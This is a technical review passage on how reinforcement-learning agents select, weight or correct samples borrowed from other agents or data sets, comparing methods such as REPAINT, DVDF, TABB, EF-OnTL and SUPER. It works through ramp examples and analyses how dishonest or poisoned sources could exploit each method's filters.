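The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If one source's environment were identical to the target's, the target could identify that source by multiplying together, for each source, the probabilities it assigns to the target's samples. Lazaric and colleagues multiply only within groups of samples that share the same state and action, then average over the groups. In a continuous environment, two samples almost never share the same state, so groups usually contain a single sample and the method only averages.

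This difference matters on the ramp. With eight successes in ten trials, a source with success rate p has a product of p⁸(1 − p)² and an average of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). The table shows how the five sources would share the borrowed samples under each formula.

| Source | Success rate | Share by product | Share by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest, same environment) | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| B (honest, wet floor) | 0.55 | 8% | 19% |
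| C (crude liar) | 0.10 | 0% | 9% |
| D (careful liar) | 0.70 | 26% | 22% |
| E (honest, same environment) | 0.82 | 33% | 25% |
| Success rate of the mixture | | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Both mixtures are much closer to the true rate of 0.80 than the 0.41 from pooling everything. But the average barely separates the good sources from the bad, and it keeps rising as p approaches 1, so a source that reported only successes would score 0.80, higher than the 0.68 for a source that matched the robot's ramp perfectly. This weakness appears when outcomes are random, but the average works well if each action has nearly the same result every time.

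To choose samples within a source, the algorithm computes each sample's relevance:

ρ = exp[ −((λ − 1) / d)² ]

Here λ is the sample's compliance with the target's data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is its average distance from the nearby target samples. The algorithm draws samples with probability proportional to their relevance ρ. For a poor match with λ = 0.2 that lies close to the target's data, at d = 0.2, the exponent is −(0.8/0.2)² = −16 and the relevance is practically zero. For an equally poor match farther away, at d = 2, the exponent is −0.16 and the relevance is 0.85. A good match with λ = 0.9 at d = 0.2 has a relevance of only 0.78, so the algorithm is less likely to draw it than the distant poor match.

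Lazaric and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately. The estimate of λ is unreliable far from the target's data, and the target most needs information in those unexplored regions. They therefore transfer a sample unless there is evidence against it, and rely on the source's overall compliance to keep out unsuitable sources.

That is sensible with honest sources, but a dishonest one can exploit it, because compliance also measures agreement only where the target has data. Suppose half of a source's samples are accurate and lie near the target's data, with a relevance of 1, and the other half are false and lie far away, with a relevance of 0.85. The false samples need not lower the source's compliance, and they would make up 46 per cent of the samples drawn from that source.

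In the main experiment, a boat crosses a river with a current. The agent chooses one of five directions each second and earns 10 for reaching the quay. It loses 10 for landing far from the quay and 2 for each step on a sandbank, which also slows the boat. The target's river has one quay and two sandbanks. The first source has the same current but lacks one of the sandbanks and has an extra quay. In the second source, the current runs the other way, and the quay and sandbanks are in different places.

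With 200 target samples, the first source received on average 93 per cent of the total compliance. Choosing samples by compliance alone improved learning considerably, but the boat still often headed for the wrong quay or crossed the sandbank, which was missing from the first source. Adding relevance removed most samples from those two areas, and the accumulated reward was 75.3 per cent better than with no transfer. Choosing samples at random did not improve results significantly. In a second test, with ten sets of five randomly generated sources, the improvement was 59.5 per cent.

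Most of the first source's samples were accurate for the target, but its best policy performed differently from the target's. As Lazaric and colleagues point out, a difference in a few states can change the whole best route, so a target may benefit from a source's samples even when the source's policy would perform poorly on the target.

### Importance weighting

After this selection, the learner treats a borrowed sample exactly like one of its own. Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning*, object that this leaves a bias that more data cannot remove, because the selected samples still come from a different environment. They keep every sample and multiply its effect on training by an importance weight:

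w = probability of the outcome in the target's environment / probability in the source's environment

The robot succeeds on the ramp 80 per cent of the time, and B succeeds 55 per cent of the time. A success from B therefore has a weight of 0.80/0.55 = 1.45, and a failure has a weight of 0.20/0.45 = 0.44. Over 100 attempts by B, the 55 successes count as 80 and the 45 failures count as 20, which matches the robot's success rate.

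The correction makes the data less informative because a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of this lost information. B's 100 samples are equivalent to about 80 unweighted ones. If C's records were accurate and came from a much steeper ramp, each success would have a weight of 8, and C's 400 samples would be equivalent to only about 62 unweighted ones.

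The loss can be much larger when outcomes are continuous and nearly deterministic. Suppose an action moves the robot a normally distributed distance, with the same standard deviation in both environments but means two standard deviations apart. The mean squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, so a thousand source samples are about as useful as 18 from the target environment. Weighting works best when the two environments produce mostly the same outcomes at different rates.

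A single weight for the whole sample can also discard useful information. If a source has the same dynamics as the target but a completely different reward, nearly every weight is close to zero, even though the recorded next states are accurate. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore compute one weight for the reward and another for the next state, so that such a source can still contribute its next states. Their algorithm first uses the reward weights to fit a model of the target's reward function. It then replaces every recorded reward with the model's estimate and learns Q-values from the recorded next states, using the next-state weights.

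Both probabilities in the ratio are usually unknown. Tirinzoni and colleagues estimate them with Gaussian processes, which fit a smooth function to the samples and give both a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. They model the rewards and next states for the target and for each source, then use these models to estimate the two ratios for each recorded outcome. DARA's pair of classifiers can also estimate the next-state ratio.

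But the weights are only as accurate as the target's model. If the robot had seen seven successes in ten trials, it would estimate its own success rate as 0.70. B's successes would then have a weight of 1.27 and its failures 0.67, giving a weighted rate of exactly 0.70, so B's hundred samples would do nothing to correct the robot's mistaken estimate. The robot can gain from these samples only if its model applies what it learned in other states, such as on slopes it has already climbed that behave much like the ramp.

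Tirinzoni and colleagues analyse the case where the target has no samples of its own and a single source has N samples. Their bound on the error in one round of learning includes an estimation term that shrinks roughly as N^(−3/16), so halving that term takes about 40 times as many samples. Another term grows with the gap between the estimated and true weights, and adding source samples does not by itself reduce it. In experiments on two classic problems and one real-world task, their method learned better than earlier approaches and remained robust when some sources differed greatly from the target.

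### Selecting samples that show good actions

A sample can fit the target's environment perfectly and still record a useless action. REPAINT, the method by Tao and colleagues that follows a teacher's policy and recomputes rewards, therefore selects samples by their advantage. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's average value under the current policy, so it measures how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do there.

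REPAINT trains an actor, the network that chooses actions, and a critic, the network that estimates values. In each round the agent collects one batch by following its own policy and another by following the teacher's. It updates the critic with its own batch only. Then it estimates the advantage of every step in the teacher's batch under the target's reward function, discards steps below a threshold ζ, and uses the rest to update the actor. The method also draws the agent's policy towards the teacher's early in training, which is called kickstarting, and gradually reduces this influence.

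Training the critic on the selected steps could bias its value estimates. Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The state's value under the current policy is about 0.5. If the agent estimates advantages from single outcomes, a winning gamble has an advantage of +0.5 and a losing one −0.5. With ζ at zero, the filter keeps the wins and discards the losses. A critic trained on the remaining steps would estimate the gamble's reward as 1, although its average is 0.1.

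Selection also affects the actor. The gamble's average advantage over all the attempts is −0.4, but the selected samples push the policy towards it. The agent's own samples can correct this later. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that selection changes the distribution in an uncontrolled way, and suggest using REPAINT early in training, then switching to ordinary learning.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robots, toy racing cars and the strategy game StarCraft II. The table shows how many training rounds each method needed to reach the best score of an agent learning alone.

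| Task and teacher | Learning alone | Kickstarting | Selected samples only | REPAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm, similar teacher | 173 | 51 | 97 | 42 |
| Reaching arm, dissimilar teacher | 173 | 73 | 127 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot, similar teacher | 997 | 363 | 623 | 334 |
| One car, opposite lane preference (first version) | 18 | not reached | not reached | 13 |
| One car, opposite lane preference (second version) | 22 | not reached | not reached | 15 |
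| Several cars, detailed reward | 100 | 34 | 75 | 29 |
| Several cars, reward for progress only | 77 | 66 | 53 | 25 |
| StarCraft II, teacher knows part of the task | 95 | 92 | 24 | 6 |

Kickstarting accounts for much of the gain when the teacher's task resembles the target's. In StarCraft II, where the teacher had learned only to build soldiers and the target also had to find and defeat enemies, the selected samples mattered far more. Used alone, they also produced a higher best score (312) than the full method (276).

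Tao and colleagues also compared REPAINT with the relevance rule of Lazaric and colleagues, adding kickstarting to both. On the reaching arm, the relevance rule worked well with a similar teacher. With a dissimilar teacher, trained on a task that penalised approaching the goal, the rule did no better than learning without a teacher. REPAINT still helped, because even this teacher sometimes took steps that were useful for the target task.

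In nearly all these experiments, the tasks had different rewards but the same dynamics, so the results provide little evidence about sources with different dynamics. The averages come from only three or five runs, and the four-legged robot's scores varied widely between runs. The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards, so it has to be set for each task.

### Combining dynamics and value

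Qiao and colleagues make a similar point about sources with different dynamics. Their December 2025 method, Dynamics- and Value-aligned Data Filtering (DVDF), adds a measure of how good a sample's action is to an existing measure of how well the sample fits the target's environment.

One experiment uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The target data are a tenth of a standard data set collected by a moderately skilled policy. The source data contain 500,000 steps of random behaviour from a robot identical to the target's and 500,000 steps of expert behaviour from a robot with a larger head. Two methods each keep 25 per cent of the source data. IGDF, which judges how plausible a next state is for the target, selects only random steps. DVDF selects a mixture of random and expert steps, and its policy scores 67, compared with 39 for IGDF. A third method, which considers only the quality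 of actions, selects mostly expert steps and scores between the two.

DVDF first trains an agent on the source data alone to estimate the advantage A of each recorded action. It then scores a step as

g(s, a, s′) = 0.7 h(s, a, s′) + 0.3 A′(s, a)

where h is IGDF's score and A′ is the advantage rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method keeps the best-scoring half of each batch of source samples and gives higher-scoring steps more weight. Suppose that a random step has h = 1.5 and A′ = 0.1, while an expert step has h = 1.2 and A′ = 0.9. IGDF would prefer the random step. DVDF scores it at 1.08 and the expert step at 1.11, so the expert step comes out slightly ahead. Even the largest possible difference in advantage can make up for a gap of only 0.43 in h, so a badly mismatched expert step still loses.

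Qiao and colleagues tested DVDF on four simulated robots, with five levels of data quality for each. They added it to both IGDF and OTDF, the filter based on transport distance. The table gives the average score per task, calculated from their totals. A score of 100 is expert performance.

| Difference between robots | Target data | Pooling | IGDF | IGDF with DVDF | OTDF | OTDF with DVDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
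| Restricted joints | 10% of the usual set | 48 | 50 | 58 | 49 | 59 |
| Body shape | 10% of the usual set | 50 | 52 | 60 | 52 | 58 |
| Restricted joints | 5,000 steps | 9 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Body shape | 5,000 steps | 15 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |

The gains are consistent on average, but they depend on whether the source data contain good actions. With restricted joints and the larger target data set, DVDF improved IGDF on all eight tasks with expert or partly expert data. On some tasks with random data, IGDF did worse with DVDF than without it, and the Hopper's score fell from 13.0 to 3.3 on one of them. With only 5,000 target steps, every method remained far below expert level. Training IGDF took nearly 12 hours with DVDF and about 7 without it.

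Part of the improvement may come from keeping a different amount of data. In these benchmark tests, IGDF kept 25 per cent of the source samples, OTDF kept 80 per cent, and both DVDF versions kept 50 per cent. The Hopper example used the same fraction for both methods, so it does not have this problem. Qiao and colleagues also varied the weight on the advantage in a further test on four tasks. Neither ignoring the advantage nor relying on it entirely worked best, which supports their main claim.

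Their theory supports the claim less strongly. They bound how far a policy trained on the source falls short of the target's best policy, using the policy's shortfall in the source environment, the largest distance between the source and target dynamics, and an error due to limited source data. This bound multiplies the distance by about twice the factor in the earlier performance-difference bound, so it is even less informative.

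To justify using the advantage, Qiao and colleagues also assume that, in every state, the learned policy chooses better-than-average actions at least as often as the policy that collected the data, and worse-than-average ones no more often. They argue that one update of a suitable learning algorithm satisfies this condition, but it may fail over a full training run, which involves many updates and imperfect value estimates. The resulting bound also contains a leftover term of order 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 before constants. The theory gives a reason to consider both quantities but does not show that a weighted sum of them selects good samples.

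A more practical objection is that DVDF measures the quality of an action in the source's environment. An action with a high advantage there may fail in the target's environment, as in Liu and Long's example of the two jumping robots. A dishonest source could also raise its samples' advantages by reporting higher rewards.

### Selecting by effect on the target's values

Target-Aligned Bellman Backup (TABB; Liu and Long, May 2026) uses the target's own value estimates instead. A sample's mismatch is the gap, described earlier, between its recorded and predicted Bellman targets. TABB weights each source sample in a batch in proportion to exp(−mismatch), so a sample with a mismatch of 1 gets about 37 per cent of the weight of one with no mismatch.

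Liu and Long tested whether the mismatch identifies harmful samples better than the transport distance used in OTDF. They took 10,000 source samples on each of two tasks, repeated each recorded action from the same state in the target's simulator, and measured the true difference in the Bellman target. This difference rose with TABB's estimate on both tasks. As transport distance increased, the difference rose and then fell on one task, and fell on the other. A small transport distance was therefore a poor guide to whether training on a sample would give the target the right value.

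With a million source samples and 5,000 target samples per task, TABB averaged 49 on twelve walking and running tasks and 57 on eight tasks with a robotic hand. The strongest competitor, MOBODY, which generates extra samples from a learned model of the target's dynamics, averaged 38 and 42. Liu and Long did not compare TABB with DVDF, and the two papers used different tasks and data, so their scores do not show which method is better.

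It is also unclear how much of TABB's gain comes from its weights. TABB uses source samples only to train the critic, while the policy learns from the target's data. The table shows the results on four tasks when source samples also trained the policy.

| Task | Pooling | TABB, with source samples also training the policy | TABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, different shape | 39 | 42 | 41 |
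| HalfCheetah, restricted joints | 12 | 9 | 42 |
| Two-legged walker, different shape | 23 | 28 | 43 |
| Hopper, restricted joints | 59 | 23 | 65 |

When source samples also trained the policy, TABB's weighting did worse than plain pooling on two of the tasks, so keeping the source's actions out of the policy was clearly important. The experiments do not include a version with equal weights and the same restriction, which would show what the weights add.

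REPAINT makes the opposite choice to TABB and uses borrowed samples only to train the policy. This fits its source, because the samples show good actions under the right dynamics, but selection distorts how often each outcome occurs. The actions in TABB's samples may not suit the target's body, but the samples can still inform value estimates.

TABB weights samples poorly when outcomes are random. On the ramp, a good predictor expects an average reward of 0.80. The mismatch is then 0.2 for a success and 0.8 for a failure, so failures get much less weight, even when the source is honest and has the same environment. With the recorded rewards, which the paper's training formula uses, weighting raises A's success rate from 0.79 to 0.87. It raises the 0.70 reported by D, the careful liar, to 0.81, which is closer to 0.80, so D appears to be the better source. The simulated robots in the experiments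 move almost deterministically, so these tests would not reveal the problem.

TABB's weights are relative, like the rankings in IGDF and OTDF. They add up to 1 within each batch, so TABB cannot reject a batch that contains only bad samples.

### When to discard, weight or correct a sample

Discarding a sample is safest when the target's environment almost never produces its outcome. The correct importance weight would be close to zero, and an error in estimating it could do more harm than losing the sample. Discarding is riskier when the outcome is merely unusual or disappointing. A filter that removes genuine failures makes an action look better than it is, so the target should compare how often outcomes occur before rejecting any.

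Weighting suits a source such as B, whose successes and failures both happen on the robot's own ramp but at different rates. The target needs enough samples of its own to estimate the ratio, and it should check the effective sample size before relying on the result. If a thousand samples have an effective sample size of only 18, the source adds little. Capping the largest weights stabilizes the estimate but brings back some of the bias that weighting was meant to remove.

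Correction works best when one part of a sample is wrong and the target agent has the correct value. The clearest case is a source with the same dynamics as the target but a different goal. For this case, Lazaric and colleagues suggested transferring only the state, action and next state, and filling in the reward from an estimate of the target's reward function. The estimate is unnecessary when the reward function is known exactly, as in REPAINT.

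Correcting the next state is harder to justify. The target needs an accurate model of its own dynamics to make the correction, and with such a model it could generate the sample without the source. If the model is poor, the corrected next state is a guess, but it looks like observed data. If the target does correct samples, it should keep the original values and the name of the source so that it can undo the change.

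A sample is difficult to judge when it comes from a region where the target has no data. The relevance rule accepts it by design. TABB may accept it too, because its prediction there comes mostly from the sources. The sample then gets a high weight because it agrees with a prediction based on similar samples.

This is often a reasonable risk with honest sources, since the target would otherwise have no information about the region. If a source might be dishonest, the target needs evidence about the source as well as the sample, as in Sedar and colleagues' vehicle study.

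## Sharing samples among agents that are still learning

So far, each source has been fixed, either a finished data set or a trained policy. In many systems, though, several agents learn the same task at once and none is an expert. One may have learned to approach a goal while another has learned to avoid an obstacle, so each can be a source for one part of the task and a target for another.

Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that two agents that exchanged randomly chosen samples did no better than an agent learning alone. When the agents instead chose samples using one of the paper's selection rules, they needed 51 per cent fewer episodes to complete the task.

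The designer has to decide who sends samples, who receives them, when, how many and which ones. The review *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that learning is affected both by who writes to a replay buffer and by when the learner uses the samples. Two methods make these decisions differently. A conference paper by Castagna and Dusparic (2023) and Castagna's 2025 thesis, both titled *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning (EF-OnTL). *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023) proposes Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay (SUPER).

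| Decision | EF-OnTL | SUPER |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends | One agent, chosen afresh for each transfer | Every agent |
| Who receives | All the other agents | All the other agents |
| When | Every few hundred episodes in most experiments, after a period of learning alone | After each batch of new samples |
| How many | A fixed number for each target, from 100 to 5,000 in the experiments | A fraction of each agent's new samples, with the best results at 1 to 10 per cent |
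| Which | Each target selects from the source's records | The sender selects, and every receiver gets the same samples |

### How EF-OnTL selects a source and its samples

In EF-OnTL, each agent estimates how unfamiliar a sample is with random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the agent trains the second to reproduce the first one's output on the samples it collects. The squared difference between the two outputs is large for unfamiliar samples and shrinks as the agent collects more samples like them, so it serves as a measure of uncertainty.

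The usual uncertainty estimate uses only the state, so an agent could appear confident in a state close to its goal even if it had never tried the action that reaches the goal. EF-OnTL therefore feeds the whole sample (state, action, reward and next state) to the networks. Castagna and Dusparic tested this by repeating one action for 250 steps, switching to another for 25, and then returning to the first. Their estimate rose when the action changed and rose again, by less, when it changed back, while the usual estimate stayed flat.

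Each agent stores its recent samples and how uncertain it was about each one when recording it. At each transfer, the agent whose stored samples have the lowest average uncertainty becomes the source, and all the others become targets. Alternatively, the source can be the agent with the highest average return over recent episodes.

Each target then passes the source's samples through its own networks and computes a confidence gap for each sample:

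gap = target's uncertainty − source's uncertainty

If the target's uncertainty about a sample is 0.30 and the source's is 0.05, the gap of 0.25 suggests that the source has learned something the target has not. If the uncertainties are 0.06 and 0.05, the gap is only 0.01 and the sample probably adds little.

The experiments compare three ways of using the gap to select samples. A target can take the samples with the largest gaps, or choose at random among those with gaps above the median. It can also combine the gap with expected surprise, the error in its own Q-value estimate for the sample, by rescaling both to between 0 and 1 and taking the samples with the highest sums. All three filters give each target a training batch suited to its own weaknesses.

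A weakness of the method is that an agent can be familiar with a situation without being skilled at it. In one of the test games, a predator in open ground sees only empty cells whatever it does, so it quickly becomes confident about samples that are useless for learning. Castagna's thesis acknowledges that the average-uncertainty rule may select an agent whose store is mostly such samples. The gap is also calculated from the outputs of different agents' networks, so it is only meaningful if those outputs are on the same scale.

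### EF-OnTL's results

The first three tasks were Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart; a predator-prey game on a grid; and Half Field Offense, a simplified football game in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The thesis adds a simulated taxi service in Manhattan with four learning agents, each responsible for its own zone.

Both works compare EF-OnTL with learning alone and with action advice, where other agents recommend an action instead of sending samples. In one form of advice, the most uncertain learner asks the other learners and follows the majority. In the other, an uncertain learner asks a panel of agents that have finished training.

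| Task | Compared with learning alone | Compared with advice from other learners | Compared with advice from trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, 5 agents | Similar until episode 1,400 of 1,800, then slightly better | Similar | Worse at first, better at the end |
| Predator-prey, 4 agents sharing | Slightly better | Similar | Higher reward, similar chance of winning |
| Half Field Offense, 3 agents | More than twice as many goals in the last 5,000 episodes | Not tested | Far behind at first, but nearly level by episode 20,000 |
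| Taxi service, 4 zones | Slightly fewer passengers' requests served | Similar | Smaller loss |

The result in Half Field Offense is the strongest, especially because each target used only 100 shared samples per transfer and fewer than 5,000 over the whole run. Castagna and Dusparic did not test advice between learners in that game because it would have required up to 30 million messages. When trained advisers were available, they were still the better choice for most of the run.

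Transferring more samples did not always help. Raising the number per transfer from 500 to 5,000 generally improved the results in Cart-Pole but generally worsened them in the predator-prey game. In a preliminary study with a trained source, 5,000 samples helped a new predator, but with 10,000 some versions did worse than learning alone. The thesis suggests that the larger batches contained too many uninformative steps.

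Castagna and Dusparic tried 18 combinations of source rule, filter and batch size in the first two tasks. In the predator-prey game, taking the largest confidence gaps usually worked best and choosing at random from those above the median usually worked worst, but the differences were small. None of the combinations used purely random selection, and they tried only one setting in Half Field Offense. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that sharing can help than that the confidence gap is the reason.

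### Sharing samples with high temporal-difference error

SUPER selects samples by temporal-difference error, the size of the bracket in the Bellman update:

error = | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

The temporal-difference error measures how far a step's outcome differs from what the agent expected. The idea of choosing samples by this error comes from prioritised experience replay, in which a single learner draws samples with large errors from its buffer more often. As *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the learner gives these samples less weight in training to correct for drawing them too often.

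In SUPER, each agent adds its new samples to its own buffer and sends those with the largest errors to all the other agents, which add them to their buffers. Every agent then trains on its own buffer as usual. The bandwidth is the fraction of samples that an agent sends. At a bandwidth of 0.1, an agent sends a sample if the sample's error is among the largest tenth of the agent's last 1,500 errors.

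Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried two other selection rules. One estimates the cut-off from the mean and variance of recent errors, and it performed about as well. The other sends samples at random with probabilities proportional to their errors, and it performed the same or worse. They suggest this is because each sample has only one chance of being sent, so a valuable sample that isn't picked then is never shared.

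SUPER was tested on seven games, including three team games on a grid. In Pursuit, eight agents learn to surround 30 randomly moving targets, and it takes at least two agents to catch one. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other. In Adversarial Pursuit, eight prey try to avoid four predators. The table gives total rewards at a bandwidth of 0.1.

| Game and training steps | No sharing | SUPER |
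|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 800,000 | 181 | 455 |
| Battle, 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Battle, 300,000 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial Pursuit, 300,000 | −720 | −506 |

In Battle, the advantage shrank as training continued, so much of it came from faster learning. In Pursuit and Battle, neither sharing every sample nor sharing a small random fraction significantly improved on no sharing, so the selection of samples also mattered.

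In Pursuit, Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied the bandwidth from 0.0001 to 1. Performance peaked between 0.01 and 0.1, and agents that shared everything ended up performing slightly worse than agents that shared nothing. One possible reason is the mix of samples in the buffer. With eight agents sharing everything, seven-eighths of an agent's incoming samples come from others, compared with 41 per cent at a bandwidth of 0.1 and about 7 per cent at 0.01.

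Selecting by error can also distort the data when outcomes are random. Suppose eight robots each try the ramp 100 times, succeed 80 times and correctly estimate its success rate as 0.80. A success then has an error of 0.2 and a failure an error of 0.8. At a bandwidth of 0.1, each robot sends the others ten failures and no successes. Every robot now has 80 successes in 170 samples, a rate of 0.47. Once the estimate falls below 0.5, successes have the larger error and the robots send those instead, so the estimate would hover around 0.5. The correction in prioritised replay does not solve this, because it adjusts for how a learner draws samples from its buffer, not for which samples entered the buffer. SUPER still performed well in Pursuit, where the targets move at random, so the benefits can outweigh this bias.

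The method also assumes that what surprises the sender will be useful to the receiver. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this a heuristic and do not expect it to work when the agents' situations are entirely different. SUPER requires that all agents have the same actions and observations and that the environment respond to each agent identically. Castagna's thesis objects that even then the same sample may affect different policies differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest using each receiver's own error instead, though this would make the system more centralised.

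### Whether bad shared samples only delay learning

Castagna's thesis concludes that if shared experience does harm, the target may take slightly longer to learn, but its eventual performance will not suffer. It argues that advice replaces the target's own decisions, while shared samples only add to what the target learns by itself. This is plausible if the target later collects enough accurate samples to outweigh the bad ones, but whether it does depends on what the bad samples contain.

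Suppose the robot can choose between the ramp, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a longer route, which succeeds half the time. It has tried each ten times, with eight successes on the ramp and five on the longer route. It usually takes the option with the higher estimated success rate, but on 5 per cent of trips it picks one of the two at random.

First, suppose a source sends 100 false successes for the longer route. The robot's estimate for that route rises to 105/110, or 0.95, so the robot starts taking it. Each failure lowers the estimate, and after about 60 trips the robot returns to the ramp, so the thesis is right in this case.

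If the source instead sends 100 false failures for the ramp, the estimate for the ramp falls to 8/110, or 0.07, and the robot takes it only when it picks it at random, on 2.5 per cent of trips. The robot needs about 157 more attempts at the ramp to bring the estimate back above 0.50, which takes around 6,300 trips and loses it about 1,800 successes. A robot that never explored at random would never recover. In the predator-prey experiments, random exploration ended at episode 7,450 but transfers continued until episode 7,500, so agents had little or no chance to correct mistakes from the last transfers by exploring at random.

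Repeated transfers can also prevent recovery. If the source sends one false failure for every new attempt the robot makes on the ramp, the estimate tends towards 0.40 and stays below the longer route's 0.50 however long training lasts.

The thesis's experiments provide only limited support for its claim. After training, the taxi fleet served slightly fewer requests with transfer than without it, and in the predator-prey game larger batches generally lowered the final test scores. Longer training might have removed these losses, but the experiments do not show that it would. The agents were also honest, so their mistakes did not concentrate on the one action the target most needed to try again.

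### Which selection signals a source can falsify

Both methods rely on numbers reported by the sender, which a corrupted source can falsify. The receiver computes other signals itself, but the source can still influence them through the samples it sends.

| Signal | Who supplies it | What a corrupted source can do |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty, used to select the source in EF-OnTL | Sender | Report a low figure |
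| Recent return, the alternative rule in EF-OnTL | Sender | Report a high figure |
| Source's uncertainty about a sample | Sender | Label every sample as certain |
| Sender's temporal-difference error, used in SUPER | Sender | Send any sample, whatever its error |
| Target's uncertainty about a sample | Receiver | Invent unfamiliar samples |
| Target's temporal-difference error | Receiver | Invent surprising rewards or next states |

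Suppose four agents use EF-OnTL and their true average uncertainties are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12. The fourth agent is the least suitable source, but it is corrupted and labels all its samples with zero uncertainty. Uncertainty cannot be negative, so no honest agent can report a lower average, and the fourth agent becomes the only source at every transfer. With 500 samples per transfer and 17 transfers, as in one of the predator-prey settings, each of the other three agents trains on 8,500 samples from the corrupted agent.

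The confidence gap then favours the false samples. Suppose a target's uncertainty is 0.05 for an accurate, familiar sample and 0.30 for a false one with an unusual reward. The source has labelled both with zero uncertainty, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.30, and the target takes the false sample first. Including the reward and next state in the uncertainty estimate makes this worse, because a false value in either can make a sample look new. Adding expected surprise doesn't help, since a false reward can also be surprising.

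If the target ignored the reported labels and assessed every source with its own networks, choosing the source whose samples seem most familiar would favour the one with the least to teach, and choosing the least familiar would favour invented data. It is also hard to detect a corrupted source from how often it teaches, because a single honest agent can do most of the teaching. This happened in a taxi experiment where two agents learned from morning requests and two from evening requests. The thesis concludes that its uncertainty estimate is unsuitable for selecting a source in such cases.

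A single lying agent has less influence in SUPER because every agent sends samples. With eight agents and a bandwidth of 0.1, each agent is meant to send a tenth of its samples, and a liar that keeps to this limit supplies about 6 per cent of the samples entering each receiver's buffer. If the liar sends all its samples while the others keep to the limit, its share rises to 38 per cent. Receivers can prevent this by setting the limit themselves.

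Even within the limit, prioritised replay can increase the liar's influence. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' settings, the chance of drawing a sample is proportional to its error raised to the power 0.6. False samples with ten times the usual error would therefore make up about 20 per cent of the draws until the receiver's estimates began to fit them. Prioritised replay partly offsets this effect by giving such samples lower weights.

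A safer version of EF-OnTL could limit how many samples a target takes from each source and draw on several sources at once. It could also estimate uncertainty from the state and action alone, which the thesis proposes as future work. A false reward or next state would then not make a sample look more useful, although a source could still invent unfamiliar states. One advantage of selecting a source by reported return rather than reported confidence is that the target can check the return by running the source's policy in its own environment.

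## Testing a source by running its policy in the target environment

The target can ask for a source's policy, run it for a few episodes and add up the reward, instead of relying on the source's own figures. Visús and colleagues list such trials among the ways to find a similar source. Sedar and colleagues use them to decide which sources to trust in a network where an adversary may have poisoned some of them. They released the study in 2024 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Vehicular Technology* in 2025.

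### Roadside units and false messages

Connected vehicles broadcast short messages that give their position, speed, acceleration and heading. Fixed stations along the road, called roadside units, receive them. Cryptography can show that a message comes from an authorised vehicle, but not that its contents are true. An authorised vehicle might report a false position or flood the network with messages. In the study, each roadside unit uses reinforcement learning to train a detector for such misbehaviour.

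The detector's state consists of recent messages and its recent answers. For each message it either raises an alarm or calls the behaviour genuine. A correct alarm brings a larger reward than a correct "genuine", and a missed attack brings a larger penalty than a false alarm. The unit can compute these rewards only if it has labels showing which messages were false. The experiments use VeReMi, an open data set of simulated traffic that contains 19 types of attack and a record of what every vehicle did. Sedar and colleagues labelled a message as an attack if it differed from this record.

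A unit that has seen little traffic can learn faster with help from other units, but an adversary may have interfered with their training. The study considers two attacks. In label flipping, an insider relabels messages from some misbehaving vehicles as genuine, so the detector learns to accept them. In policy induction, an outsider slightly alters what the detector observes during training to steer it towards a policy the outsider has chosen.

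Both attacks damage the source's detector, and the source's operator may pass on the bad policy without knowing it. Neither attack is designed to get past the target's trust test, so the study tests the method against poisoned sources but not against an adversary who adapts to it.

### From trial returns to trust scores

The target runs the policy πᵢ of each source i in its own environment for a fixed number of episodes, N. It adds up the rewards, using its own reward function:

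Gᵢ = R₁(πᵢ) + R₂(πᵢ) + … + R_N(πᵢ)

Sedar and colleagues call this total the source's semantic relatedness to the target. They use the term to describe a whole policy, but it comes from REPAINT, where Tao and colleagues apply it to individual samples that serve the target's goal even if the two tasks are not alike.

The target then rescales the totals so that the best source gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

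Tᵢ = (Gᵢ − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

This is the source's trust score. The target accepts all sources whose scores reach the trust threshold and draws the transferred samples from them in proportion to their scores. If three sources pass with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, they supply 40, 36 and 24 per cent of the samples.

During training, the target collects samples with its own policy and the accepted policies, and stores them in one buffer. For each sample it draws, it compares the Bellman target with its current Q-value to decide whether to keep the sample. Sedar and colleagues have the target stop using transferred samples after an early phase and continue with ordinary Q-learning, because they expect differences between the units' data to introduce bias.

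### What the recomputed rewards protect against

As printed, the algorithm generates the transferred samples by running the source policies in the target's environment and computes the rewards there too, so the target does not need to rely on any of the source's records. A poisoned policy can choose a bad action, but the sample still records the result accurately because the environment supplies the next state and the target's own function supplies the reward.

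The target would lose this protection if it tested a policy and then accepted the source's stored samples. On the ramp from the earlier example, suppose all five sources supply the same policy, which is to drive up. The policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the robot runs it, even if it came from C or D, the two liars. The trial shows that the policy works, but it provides no evidence about the 500 samples that C and D falsified.

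Running each policy ten times gives the robot 60 attempts of its own instead of ten, and the standard error of its estimate falls from about 0.13 to 0.05. The robot can also use these attempts to check the sources' reported success rates.

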